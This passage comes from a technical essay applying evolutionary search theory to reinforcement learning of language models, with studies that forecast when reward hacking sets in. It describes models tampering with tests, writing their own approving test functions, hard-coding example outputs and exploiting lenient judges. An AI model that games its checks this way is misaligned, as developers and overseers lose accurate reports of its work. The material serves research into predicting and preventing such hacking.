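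A penalty for drifting from the starting model does change the outcome. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives replicator-like dynamics for such training, in which a strategy's effective reward falls as its probability rises above its starting value. Setting the growth rates to zero gives a final probability proportional to (starting probability) × e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. In the example, the sound method ends up ahead only if β is below 0.3 / ln 200, or about 0.057. With a β of 0.1 the shortcut stays about ten times as common however long training goes on. (These values are not comparable with GRPO's published coefficients, because GRPO rescales its rewards.)

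An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying varied, pulls towards equal probabilities rather than the starting ones. Mei and colleagues proved that with this bonus, training converges exponentially fast to a policy proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is the reward and τ is the strength of the bonus. With a τ of 0.1, the sound method would end up about twenty times as common as the shortcut. A KL penalty of the same strength would leave the shortcut more common, because it preserves the shortcut's 200-fold head start.

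Without a penalty of this kind, a run can still end on an inferior strategy because it stops too soon, and 200,000 time units is too long for any practical run. Any failure worse than slowness must come from finite sampling, weights that strategies share, or rewards that rise only with practice, all of which the idealised model leaves out.

### Finite groups of rollouts

With 16 rollouts in a group, the chance that at least one uses the sound method is 1 − 0.999^16, or 1.6%. Groups of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, would raise that chance to 6.2%. Groups with no such rollout don't reinforce the sound method, because a sampled update changes each strategy's logit only through the rollouts that used it.

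Training on a group may favour the shortcut even when the group contains the sound method. Suppose a group of 16 has twelve failed attempts, three shortcuts of which two pass, and one sound rollout that passes. Each of the three passing rollouts has an advantage of +2.08, and each failing one has −0.48. The sound method therefore gets +2.08 in total and the shortcut gets +3.68. Within a group, a shortcut that passes gets the same advantage as a sound rollout, so the difference between pass rates of 0.7 and 1.0 becomes visible only over many groups.

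Rad and colleagues compare this sampling error to genetic drift. Its typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts. In a group of 16 rollouts, the sound method's share has a standard deviation of 0.0079, eight times the method's actual probability.

Drift can remove a bit value from a population of strings, but it cannot completely remove a strategy from a softmax policy, because a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. In practice the difference may not matter much. In the exact calculation, the probability of a sound rollout falls as low as 0.002%, at which point about one group in 3,100 would contain one. With sampled updates, the probability could fall further.

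In July 2026, Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what it learns, published a toy model of this with three options: failing the task, completing it faithfully, and hacking it. Faithful completion is possible on only 80% of tasks, but the hack always works. The hack therefore has the higher reward, and with exact updates it must eventually displace the other two.

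Before then, the outcome depends on the starting point. If faithful completion and hacking start out equally likely, exact updates lead to hacking. If hacking starts out rare enough, the policy learns faithful completion first, and moves on to hacking only with much longer training. With sampled updates, the outcome also varies between runs. A few runs sampled the hack early, reinforced it, and ended up hacking, even from some starting points where exact updates did not lead to hacking within the chosen training length. Larger batches and a lower learning rate made sampled runs follow the exact path more closely.

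Geodesic also looked at two strategies with equal rewards. With exact updates, whichever starts out more common eventually dominates, because plain gradient ascent raises its logit faster, making it more common still. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the two would stay constant. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the ratio between two equally good strategies always widens under plain gradient ascent.

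Suppose two strategies that always pass start at 2% and 1% of rollouts, and everything else fails. By the time failures have dropped to a tenth of all rollouts, the ratio between the two has grown from 2:1 to about 16:1, even though the checker rewards both equally. If one is an honest solution and the other tampers with the tests, their starting probabilities determine which one the model learns, unless chance in early sampling reverses which is ahead.

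Geodesic applied the same calculation to a model's motives. Two motives that produce the same behaviour in training earn the same reward, even if they lead to different behaviour elsewhere, so their starting probabilities determine which one survives. This result assumes that motives are separate options, each with its own logit. Geodesic presented its mathematical models as aids to intuition, not as evidence about real training runs.

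### The Price equation

The replicator equation tracks the shares of competing strategies, while the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, tracks the average of any measurable trait, such as an answer's length or whether it agrees with a hint. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for a training step.

Let s be an output's trait score, and let w be its probability after the step divided by its probability before. The average of w under the old policy is 1, because the new probabilities have to add up to 1. The new average of the trait is the old-policy average of w × (new s). Writing the new s as the old s plus a change Δs, and subtracting the old average, gives

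change in average trait = average of (w × s) − average of s + average of (w × Δs)

Since w averages 1, the first two terms are the covariance of w and s. This leaves

change in average trait = covariance(w, s) + average of (w × Δs)

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if the step tends to raise the probability of outputs with more of the trait, whether or not the trait affected their reward. The last part, the transmission term, covers changes in the trait scores themselves.

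For example, suppose a step raises the shortcut's probability from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers the probability of everything else from 0.80 to 0.75. If 60% of shortcut rollouts and 20% of the others contain a bulleted list, the share of all rollouts with a list rises from 28% to 30%. Here w is 1.25 for shortcut rollouts and 0.9375 for the others, and its covariance with the trait is 0.02, which accounts for the whole increase. If the step also changed how the model writes shortcut solutions, so that 64% of them now had lists, the transmission term would add 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01.

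Whether there is a transmission term depends on what counts as one member of the population. If each member is a single text, training cannot change whether it contains a list. Soubki and colleagues therefore get a transmission term of zero for any trait that depends only on the prompt and the output. The average for a whole strategy can still change, because training makes some of its texts more likely relative to others. Soubki and colleagues also discuss traits inside the network, such as the strength of a particular pattern of activity, which can change for a fixed text when the weights change.

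In *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (1995), Altenberg put Holland's schema theorem into the form of Price's equation. The trait is 1 if a string belongs to a schema and 0 if it does not, so its average is the schema's share of the population, and Price's equation gives the change in that share. Adding an upper bound on how often crossover breaks up the schema produces Holland's theorem.

Altenberg's criticism was that the schema theorem holds whether or not the search is working. Suppose a genetic algorithm is searching for a single high-scoring string among equally bad ones. Once the population contains that string, selection makes short schemas that include it more common, as the theorem requires, but crossover mostly turns copies of it back into bad strings. To learn whether the search is making progress, Altenberg chose a different trait, whether a string's fitness exceeds a given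 level. The resulting equation shows that selection helps a genetic algorithm beat random search only if fitter parents tend to have more high-scoring offspring.

The same criticism applies to language models. The Price equation would hold exactly even if each step changed the weights at random. It also needs w, which Soubki and colleagues calculate by comparing the model before and after the step, so it explains a change that has already happened. Predicting a change requires working out w from the rewards, which the replicator equation does only in the idealised case. Soubki and colleagues went on to test the equation on small models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

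### Strategies that improve with practice

The Price equation can also describe changes in average reward. Under the replicator equation with fixed rewards, the selection term is the variance of the strategies' rewards, so average reward rises as long as those rewards differ. This is a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Altenberg derives from the Price equation. The transmission term measures how much the strategies themselves improve.

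Suppose the sound method passes only 20% of the time at first, because the model makes mistakes in its reasoning, but would always pass after enough practice. The shortcut still passes 70% of the time. Under the replicator equation, the sound method's probability grows for the first 0.7 time units, while the policy's average reward is below 0.2. As the shortcut becomes more common, the average rises above 0.2 and the sound method's probability starts to fall. After ten units it is about 0.003%, compared with 9% if the sound method's reward had been 1.0.

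Whether practice can improve the sound method enough for it to survive depends on how many rollouts use it. Suppose each time unit takes ten updates and each update uses 1,000 rollouts. If the method's pass rate stayed at 20%, it would get about 47 rollouts over an unlimited run. Plain gradient ascent removes rare strategies more slowly, but it would still give the sound method only about 450 of the first million rollouts. Unless the model can learn the method from that few attempts, most of them failures, training never reaches the higher reward that the method would eventually have produced.

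This is the closest match to deception in the older sense. As in Stillwell's switch-bit problem, selection eliminates the better option before it has developed enough to score higher. Exact updates and unlimited time do not help, because the shortcut earns more measured reward while the choice is being made. A developer can change the result without changing the reward by having the model practise the sound method beforehand, until that method passes more than 70% of the time.

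Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, similarly describes training as making well-rewarded behaviours both more frequent and more skilled, with both effects spreading to other tasks according to how similar they are. The shortcut may therefore improve with practice too, which would raise the pass rate the sound method has to beat. The developer would then have to provide practice in the sound method early.

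### Strategies that share weights

The equations so far give every strategy its own logit, but a language model uses one set of weights for all of them, so reinforcing a rollout changes the probability of every other text, including responses to other prompts.

For a rare strategy, these side effects can easily outweigh its own reinforcement. At the start of the original example, where the sound method always passes, plain gradient ascent raises its logit at 0.0009 per unit and the shortcut's at 0.11. Suppose that reinforcing the shortcut also lowers the sound method's logit by 1% of the shortcut's own gain, perhaps because the two strategies start with different opening sentences and the update makes the shortcut's opening more likely. That loss, 0.0011 per unit, is larger than the sound method's own gain. If the strategies share useful steps, the side effect could just as well be positive.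 Its sign can't be predicted from the rewards.

There is some evidence that training doesn't adjust strategies one by one. Cai, Cao and colleagues (*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, 2026) broke the total change in a model's weights into components and found that the largest alone recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. A change this simple can still affect the output in complicated ways, but it is hard to reconcile with hundreds of strategies changing independently.

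Barzdukas and colleagues showed the effect between prompts. They first trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate a mixture of two characters. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. The same questions appeared under both labels, and the model initially chose each character about half the time. They then used reinforcement learning on A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers.

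The model learnt to be Alice every time. Its accuracy on A-labelled questions rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%, and its accuracy on B-labelled questions fell from 40% to zero. Training on B-labelled questions had the opposite effect. The replicator picture describes this experiment well, because the model contained a small number of complete strategies and training mostly changed how often it used each one. But Barzdukas and colleagues had built those strategies in, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary models contain such distinct strategies.

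Sharing between prompts can also help a rare strategy. Imagine 500 tasks, each with its own special trick that starts at a probability of 0.2, and one general strategy that starts at 0.001 on every task and earns the same reward. If the general strategy has a single logit for all the tasks, that logit receives 500 contributions of 0.001 while each trick's logit receives one of 0.2, so it rises two and a half times as fast. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more diverse training tasks can compensate for a lower starting probability in this way, and the strategy of concern is reasoning about how to get reward. A genetic algorithm that works on a single problem has no equivalent effect.

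### Crossover and the starting population

GRPO has no crossover. A language model can combine steps it learnt from different rollouts, but it does so through its weights. The parts of the older theory that depend on cutting and joining strings, including the defining length of a schema and the building block hypothesis, therefore have no direct counterpart in GRPO. The results about selection, drift and hitchhiking are more likely to apply, because they require only a process that copies or reweights whole candidates.

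Reward training also starts from a different point than a genetic algorithm, which usually begins with random strings. The definition of deception averages over all possible strings equally, which would be meaningless for a language model because almost every sequence of tokens is gibberish and earns nothing. The relevant averages are over what the model actually writes, and these depend on its earlier training. Two models can therefore face the same tasks and the same checker, yet only one may be led to the shortcut. Grefenstette's objection that static averages ignore the actual population is much more serious here, because the population is far from random before the search begins.

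Earlier training also limits which strategies reinforcement learning can find. Rad and colleagues point out that in their equations a strategy with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, so reinforcement learning can only reweight what the model already does. A real model gives every text some probability, and shared weights can make a new strategy more likely before it has ever succeeded, so the limit is less strict than the equations imply. The limit still matters for strategies that require many unlikely choices in a row. A solution that needs ten steps, each with a probability of 5%, turns up about once in ten trillion rollouts. Completing laps on Boat Race was similarly out of reach, since no rollout ever did it.

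## Which shortcuts the theory covers, and what it predicts about them

In a deceptive landscape, the solution people want has the highest score, but the search fails to reach it. In much reward hacking, the shortcut has the highest score, so a search that ends there has succeeded and the fault is in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often the result of an agent optimising its objective exactly as specified. A theory of misled searches cannot explain that kind of failure, and a better search would make it worse.

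Whether the older theory applies to a shortcut therefore depends on how the shortcut's average training reward compares with the sound method's, measured after the model has practised each strategy as much as the run allows.

| The shortcut pays | Example | Where an ideal search would end |
|---|---|---|
| Less than the sound method | Answering a question about an image without zooming in | The sound method |
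| The same | Listing the answers to the examples instead of finding the rule behind them | Either, or a mixture |
| More | Tampering with tests for code the model cannot fix | The shortcut |

### When the shortcut pays less

Boat Race, where the boat stepped on and off one tile instead of completing laps, belongs here. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic case. A model could answer questions about images and videos by reasoning in text alone, or first zoom in or select a video frame. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model had just learnt the visual operations from worked examples and used them in about 55% of rollouts, but not very well. Reasoning in text earned more, and many questions didn't require a closer look. After 240 steps of ordinary training, the model had stopped using the visual operations entirely.

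Su and colleagues then added a bonus for trying the operations, which shrinks to zero once enough rollouts use them. Use of the operations fell for 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and then rose to around 80% as the model became good at them. This model beat the one trained without the bonus on all four benchmarks, by an average of 2.5 points. This fits the pattern of Stillwell's switch-bit problem. The bonus changed the reward, so this is not a pure test of the search method. But the benchmarks measured accuracy, as the original reward did, so the visual method probably received more of that reward in the end.

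The bonus was meant to remedy one shortcut, but it created another in a model that had not learnt to recover from failed operations. That model called the operations, ignored the results, and answered from text, which earned it both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer. Unlike the first shortcut, this one came from a flaw in the reward.

### When it pays the same or more

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studies tasks in which a model has to find a rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tests only whether the output gives each example train the right direction. A model can pass by finding the rule or by listing each train's direction, and it earns the same reward either way.

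Ties like this are common when rewards depend only on final answers. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes solutions that jump to the correct answer through a step that human annotators could not follow. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examines 1,000 solutions. In those with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but received the same reward as the correct steps.

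Two strategies that earn the same reward when they succeed may differ in how often they succeed. If a model finds the right rule 90% of the time but lists the examples correctly 99% of the time, listing earns more reward on average.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) describes a shortcut that clearly earns more reward, from OpenAI's experiments with o3-mini on coding tasks. When the grader checked only whether the tests passed, attempts to cheat by modifying the tests rose to nearly 80%. Penalising tampering as well was enough to keep the model from learning to cheat.

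How much reward a shortcut earns relative to honest work also depends on the model's ability. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that hacking declined temporarily, then returned most strongly when legitimate reward was scarce. Tampering may therefore earn more reward than honest work on hard problems and the same amount on easy ones. Standard task scores don't reliably show whether a model is using a shortcut. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models learnt exploits that raised their reward, while their standard task scores sometimes stayed the same or even improved.

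When the shortcut earns more reward than the intended solution, the older theory may still help predict how soon a run reaches the shortcut, since training has to sample a rare shortcut before it can reinforce it. But the theory does not explain the run's final result as a failure of search.

### The Policy Cliff

Xu argues that ties make the best policy extremely sensitive to the reward. The proof treats writing as a series of token choices. Each choice has an optimal value, which is the total reward the model could still earn by choosing optimally from then on. Small changes in the reward change these values only slightly. If each reward changes by at most ε, each optimal value changes by at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

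The optimal policy can change much more abruptly. If two strategies both earn 1, any mixture of them is optimal. If the reward for one rises by 0.001, the only optimal policy is to use that one every time. Xu proved that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can break any tie in favour of a chosen option. To remain optimal, a policy that had spread its probability evenly over m tied options would have to move (m − 1)/m of it to that option, which is half for two options and 90% for ten.

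Xu uses this result to explain why a model may suddenly change its style after a minor change in reward, and why a small bonus for the right format can work so well. But the theorem is about the best possible policy, and applying it to a real training run requires several assumptions.

Exact ties are probably rarer in practice than in the theory. Almost any two opening sentences have the same optimal value, because a model that continued perfectly could still reach the right answer from either. Real models make mistakes, so a muddled opening lowers their chance of success. If one method passes 98% of the time and another 97%, a bonus of less than 0.01 for the second cannot make it score higher. Xu also treats short and long correct answers as tied, but when γ is below 1, a reward at the end of a longer answer is worth less.

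A run also has to last long enough to approach the optimum. Under the replicator equation, two strategies that start equally common and differ by 0.001 in reward take about 690 time units to reach a ratio of 2:1. In the earlier example, the sound method took 17.7 time units to catch up.

GRPO can be far more sensitive than this, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group pass and four of them earn an extra 0.001. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half the group had failed. But if four rollouts fail, and two of the four that pass earn the bonus, the passing rollouts get +1.001 and +0.999, and the bonus hardly matters. An abrupt switch is therefore most plausible late in training, when nearly every rollout passes. (Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which weakens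 the effect of very small bonuses.)

Bonuses that keep the policy varied, or penalties that keep it close to its starting point, remove the jump. Xu proved that with an entropy bonus of strength α, the policy at each choice shifts by at most ε / (2α(1 − γ)). In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the earlier formula for a KL penalty of strength β to compare pairs of answers. A difference in reward multiplies the ratio of their starting probabilities by e^(difference / β). Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards, a difference of 0.01 changes the ratio by a factor of 1.1 when β is 0.1, and by a factor of about 22,000 when β is 0.001, the coefficient Xu used. The ratio still changes continuously with reward, but GX-Chen and colleagues note that with so weak a penalty the model effectively has a single solution.

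The experimental evidence is thin. Xu trained a 72-billion-parameter model using three reward models, then repeated the training with a slight change to one of them. Scores on several safety and human-values benchmarks shifted considerably. But this compares only two trained models, and Xu mentions that reinforcement learning results commonly vary from run to run, so some of the shift might have occurred without the change. Xu acknowledges that the theory lacks systematic testing.

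Rad and colleagues came closer to testing a tie when they corrupted the rewards for Python tasks, with five runs per setting and no KL penalty. When right and wrong programs were equally likely to earn the reward, accuracy ended at 13.4%, close to where it started, at about 13%. Accuracy fell to 0.16% when wrong programs were 10 percentage points more likely to be rewarded, but rose by only 2 to 3 points when right programs were 30 points more likely to be rewarded. Rad and colleagues suggest that some of this asymmetry may come from answers that grew too long and got cut off, which the training software scored as failures.

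### Six predictions

The theory suggests six predictions about language model training. They are inferences from the results in the earlier sections, and the researchers who studied genetic algorithms did not make them. There are also two simpler competing accounts.

One explanation is that the reward is faulty, so a shortcut spreads because the checker accepts it, and the details of the search matter little. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) works out when training will raise the checker's reward while lowering correctness. The other explanation is that training mostly amplifies the starting model's habits. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this, reporting that directly adjusting a model's internal features, mostly ones related to formatting, recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But existing habits are unlikely to explain every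 shortcut, since *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared trained models with their starting points and found that training had created new hacking.

**Prediction 1: where the shortcut earns less reward, more sampling and variety help.** Larger groups of rollouts give training more chances to reinforce a rare sound method, and give the model more practice at it, provided the method turns up sometimes. The prediction fails if runs with many more rollouts per prompt settle on the inferior shortcut just as often. The faulty-reward explanation does not predict any benefit, because the checker already ranks the strategies correctly in this case. The explanation based on the model's starting habits doesn't clearly predict one either, since those habits are the same whatever the group size.

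KL penalties complicate tests of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a KL penalty only opposes the pull towards a single outcome and needs careful tuning. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), a strong penalty preserved variety with little loss of performance on one task but greatly reduced success on another. If a penalty stops the model from learning anything, the absence of a shortcut is not evidence for the theory.

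**Prediction 2: where the shortcut's reward is equal or higher, more sampling and variety bring it sooner.** If a shortcut appears in one rollout in 10,000, a run with 1,000 rollouts per step will first sample it after about ten steps on average, and a run with 8,000 after fewer than two. The larger run saves steps but not total rollouts. If the rewards are exactly equal, sampling the shortcut sooner does not mean it will overtake a sound method that started ahead. In Geodesic's toy model, larger batches also prevented some lucky early takeovers, so a fair test would compare the typical onset over many runs. The prediction is wrong if shortcuts with higher rewards usually set in later as sampling and variety increase.

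The faulty-reward explanation makes the same prediction, since a stronger search should find the fault faster, so confirming it alone would be only weak evidence for the older theory. Finding that the same change in settings reduced shortcuts that earn less reward and made those that earn more appear sooner would be much more informative, because neither rival account clearly predicts these opposite effects.

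**Prediction 3: loss of variety comes before lock-in.** Lock-in here means the point after which correcting the reward no longer brings back the sound method within a fixed number of steps. If it meant only that most rollouts use the shortcut, the prediction would be trivial, since that is already a loss of variety. Researchers could find the lock-in point by saving the model at intervals, correcting the reward for each saved copy, and seeing which copies recover. The prediction fails if models lock in while their successful rollouts still use many different methods. Explaining shortcuts by a faulty reward alone doesn't predict the order of events. Explaining them by the model's starting habits predicts narrowing, because training concentrates on whatever was already common, but not that recovery becomes difficult only afterwards.

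**Prediction 4: measurements of the starting model alone are not enough to forecast shortcuts.** Altenberg's function was easy with crossover and very hard with mutation alone, and UMDA's success on DeceptiveLeadingBlocks depended on how many strings it selected. Group size, learning rate and penalties should similarly affect which shortcut emerges in a language model, and when. This prediction would be wrong if a score calculated only from the starting model reliably forecast both across runs with different settings.

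The theory differs most from the starting-habits account on this prediction, because strong habits should make such forecasts possible. The faulty-reward account makes the same prediction as the theory, since a forecaster would also have to inspect the checker. The starting model clearly matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of one model responded differently to identical rollouts and random rewards. But one checkpoint also responded differently to two kinds of input. A stricter test could use a method from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) and set a behaviour's starting probability deliberately, for instance by training a model to produce a certain quotation 20% of the time. Varying the training settings as well would show how much of the outcome the starting probability explains.

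**Prediction 5: task order changes the outcome.** Order matters if the model gets better at a strategy by practising it. Suppose some tasks allow tampering and others do not. If the tamper-proof tasks come first, the model may become so good at honest solutions that tampering offers no advantage later. Honest solutions may become too rare to practise if those tasks come last. The replicator equation with fixed rewards does not predict this effect, because the final ratio of two strategies then depends only on the total difference in their rewards, which is the same in any order.

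The prediction would be wrong if runs that use the same tasks in different orders ended with the same mixture of strategies, apart from ordinary variation between runs. Each run should end by training on the same mixture of tasks, because otherwise the last tasks could dominate just because they were the most recent. Explanations that attribute shortcuts to a faulty reward or to the model's starting habits do not, in their simplest forms, predict that task order has a lasting effect.

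**Prediction 6: Unrewarded traits can spread when they accompany rewarded behavior.** This is hitchhiking, which Soubki and colleagues define to include the suppression of traits as well as their spread. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attached an irrelevant tag to factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and left mathematics problems untagged during training. A needless search does not lower the reward if the final answer is right, so the reward does not discourage a model from searching whenever it sees the tag. Some of the trained models did search more on tagged mathematics problems.

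The Price equation holds whatever happens, but a version of this prediction could be tested by measuring how strongly many harmless traits correlate with reward early in training and then checking which ones spread. The prediction fails if the strongly correlated traits spread no more often than the rest. If starting habits explain the spread instead, traits that are already common should spread, so rare traits that correlate strongly with reward would distinguish the two explanations. Calling every missing penalty a fault in the reward would not identify which of the many unpenalised traits will spread.

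## Experiments that try to forecast reward hacking

Forecasting reward hacking is most useful before training starts, while the tasks and settings are still easy to change. According to Prediction 4, measuring the starting model alone would not be enough to make such a forecast. In 2026, several groups tested forecasts by planting loopholes in small training environments and recording when models began to exploit them. They usually tried to predict the onset, which is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts show reward hacking.

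*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 325 training runs and over 19 million rollouts. The runs used 33 recipes, each combining a starting model, an order of tasks, and settings such as the learning rate. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters with GRPO on LeetCode programming problems.

### Two planted loopholes

In most runs, the prompt said that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the program, but didn't show the function. A model could write its own version, and the checker would accept any program that passed that version. In the other 20 runs, the checker accepted any program that passed the few example tests in the prompt, so a model could write a program that returned the expected output for each example.

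The reward was 0.5 if the program compiled, plus 3 if it passed either the full hidden tests or the planted check, so a successful hack and a correct program both earned 3.5. Attempting the hack probably earned more on average, at least on the harder problems, because small models often fail medium and hard LeetCode problems, whereas a test function that approves everything is easy to write. No solution earned more than a successful hack, so these experiments don't test the kind of failure that the older theory explains best, in which the search misses a solution with a higher reward.

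The measured onset also depends on what counts as a hack. For the `run_tests()` loophole, Deng and colleagues count failed attempts to cheat, and also correct programs whose own tests are weaker than the hidden ones, because they see an intent to hack in the latter. However, a model that solves the problem and adds two honest but incomplete tests might also be counted, so some of the rollouts that count towards onset may contain good solutions. The definition for the other loophole is stricter, requiring a program to pass every example and none of the remaining tests.

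### How the simulator works

SimHack is a simulator that predicts when reward hacking will begin under a training recipe, without training a model on it. For each problem, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else, not the model's weights.

1. Estimate the three probabilities for every problem by sampling the starting model.
2. Take the problems that the recipe schedules for the current step, and randomly draw the specified number of imaginary rollouts for each.
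3. Give each imaginary rollout an advantage by comparing its reward with others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use these advantages to adjust the probabilities for all the problems, including those not in the current step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the end of the run, and record the onset.

Because the draws are random, Deng and colleagues repeat the simulation 100 times to get a range of possible onsets.

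The adjustment in step 4 works on logits. Each problem has one offset for hacking and another for correct answers, both starting at zero. Leaving out some smoothing between steps, the update is

new offset = (1 + A) × old offset + b

The multiplicative part, A, strengthens or weakens the changes made so far, while b adds a new change. Both depend on the rollouts in the current step and on the learning rate.

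Suppose a problem starts with a 5% chance of a hack, 15% of a correct answer and 80% of anything else. If b for hacking stays at 0.5, A is zero and the offset for correct answers doesn't change, the chance of a hack rises to 8% after one step and 39% after five. If A is 0.2 instead, the chance after one step is still 8%, because there is no earlier change to strengthen, but after five steps it is 68%.

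The simulator learns from real reference runs how much a rollout on one problem affects each of the others. With 992 problems and two behaviours, there are almost four million such effects, too many to estimate separately. SimHack therefore gives each pair of problem and behaviour a few short lists of numbers that describe how it influences other pairs and how they influence it. It adjusts these numbers until the predicted probabilities match the behaviour in the reference runs as closely as possible. The fitted numbers provide an estimate of the side effects of shared weights, which the equations of selection could not provide.

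### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator on ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random task order. They then used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the median onset of another five. The table gives the average relative errors over many such splits.

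| Recipe for the larger model | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Problems the starting model hacks most come first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Problems the starting model hacks most come last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
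| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The zeros in the second-to-last row probably mean that no run with the lower learning rate reached onset, since the researchers recorded the final step as the onset for runs that never reached it. Without that recipe, the averages are 12.9% and 26.9%. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real onsets, compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

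The simulation can beat real runs because onset varies so much between runs of the same recipe that the median of five is a noisy estimate, whereas the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs. With enough real runs, its advantage would presumably disappear. The two methods were about equal on a measure of how early the earliest fifth of runs reach onset, with losses of 7.9% and 8.3%.

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, and a single run of the larger model takes about 49. Once fitted, the simulator needs very little computation. This comparison leaves out the sampling in step 1, which generates 1,024 rollouts for each of 992 problems. That is about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as in an average run of the larger model. Each one takes less computation than a rollout in a training run because the model isn't trained on it, but a developer with only two or three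 recipes to compare might do better to run them all.

### Choosing a safer task order

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose a curriculum, the order in which a model trains on its tasks. They simulated a set of curricula and picked four of their own designs that looked promising. They then trained real models on these four and on four simpler orders: random, easy problems first, the problems that the starting model hacked most first, and those same problems last.

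With the selected curricula, hacking began 96.6% later on average than with the four simpler orders. One of those orders, easy problems first, reached onset unusually early, so the gain over a random order alone could be smaller. Before onset, models trained with the selected curricula also wrote correct programs without hacking slightly more often, a relative increase of 4.7%. Across all eight curricula, the rank correlation between predicted and actual onset was 0.79.

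The simulator can also rank problems by how strongly hacking on them encourages hacking elsewhere. With the example-test loophole, a typical hack on the top-ranked problem returned the right answers for the three examples and 0 for everything else. Such hard-coding was at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the examples, but it later dominated training. The follow-up training runs tested the curricula but did not test whether removing the top-ranked problems would help.

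The early onset of reward hacking under easy-first ordering is a practical concern because this ordering is common in reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues suggest that it leaves the difficult problems until late in training, when correct rollouts are too scarce to compete much with hacks. The early onset partly supports prediction 5, that task order matters, but the prediction concerned the final mixture of strategies and this experiment measured only timing. The result also suggests that early practice on easy problems does not protect a model later, perhaps because the model could already solve them and learnt little.

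Reward hacking also began in fewer steps with more rollouts per problem, as both prediction 2 and the faulty-reward account imply it should here. However, the runs with 64 rollouts per problem kept 16 problems in each step, so each step had 1,024 rollouts instead of 256. Hacking that began in fewer steps could still have taken more rollouts in total.

### How much the starting rate reveals

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. They also found that the same starting model could have very different onsets under different recipes. This supports prediction 4. But Jessica Li had found the starting hacking rate quite informative in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026).

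Li trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly added a reward for using a particular word. The word was different in each run.

| Secret word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
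| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The order is exactly what the starting rates would predict. However, all six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, and the lowest three match one, two and three stories. If the sample was 640 stories, the order of the true rates of "Tuesday" and "ocean" could easily be reversed. The table is better evidence of a large difference between common and rare words than of the exact relationship among rare ones.

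The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Li changed only the secret word, while Deng and colleagues compared different models and recipes. Li also found that onset depended on more than the starting rate. In another set of runs, the secret word was always "silver", and the model had to follow a list of writing rules. Onset came after 38 steps if the model had to satisfy every rule to earn the open part of the reward, but after 77 if it got partial credit for each of seven rules. Prime Intellect attributes the difference to steady progress on the open task competing with the hidden reward.

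Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, add the checker to the calculation. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, using a second language model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept meaningless answers, such as a single opening bracket or the words "Thought process:". A meaningless answer earns reward only if the model writes it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues define its exposure as

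exposure = probability of writing it × probability of acceptance × rollouts per step

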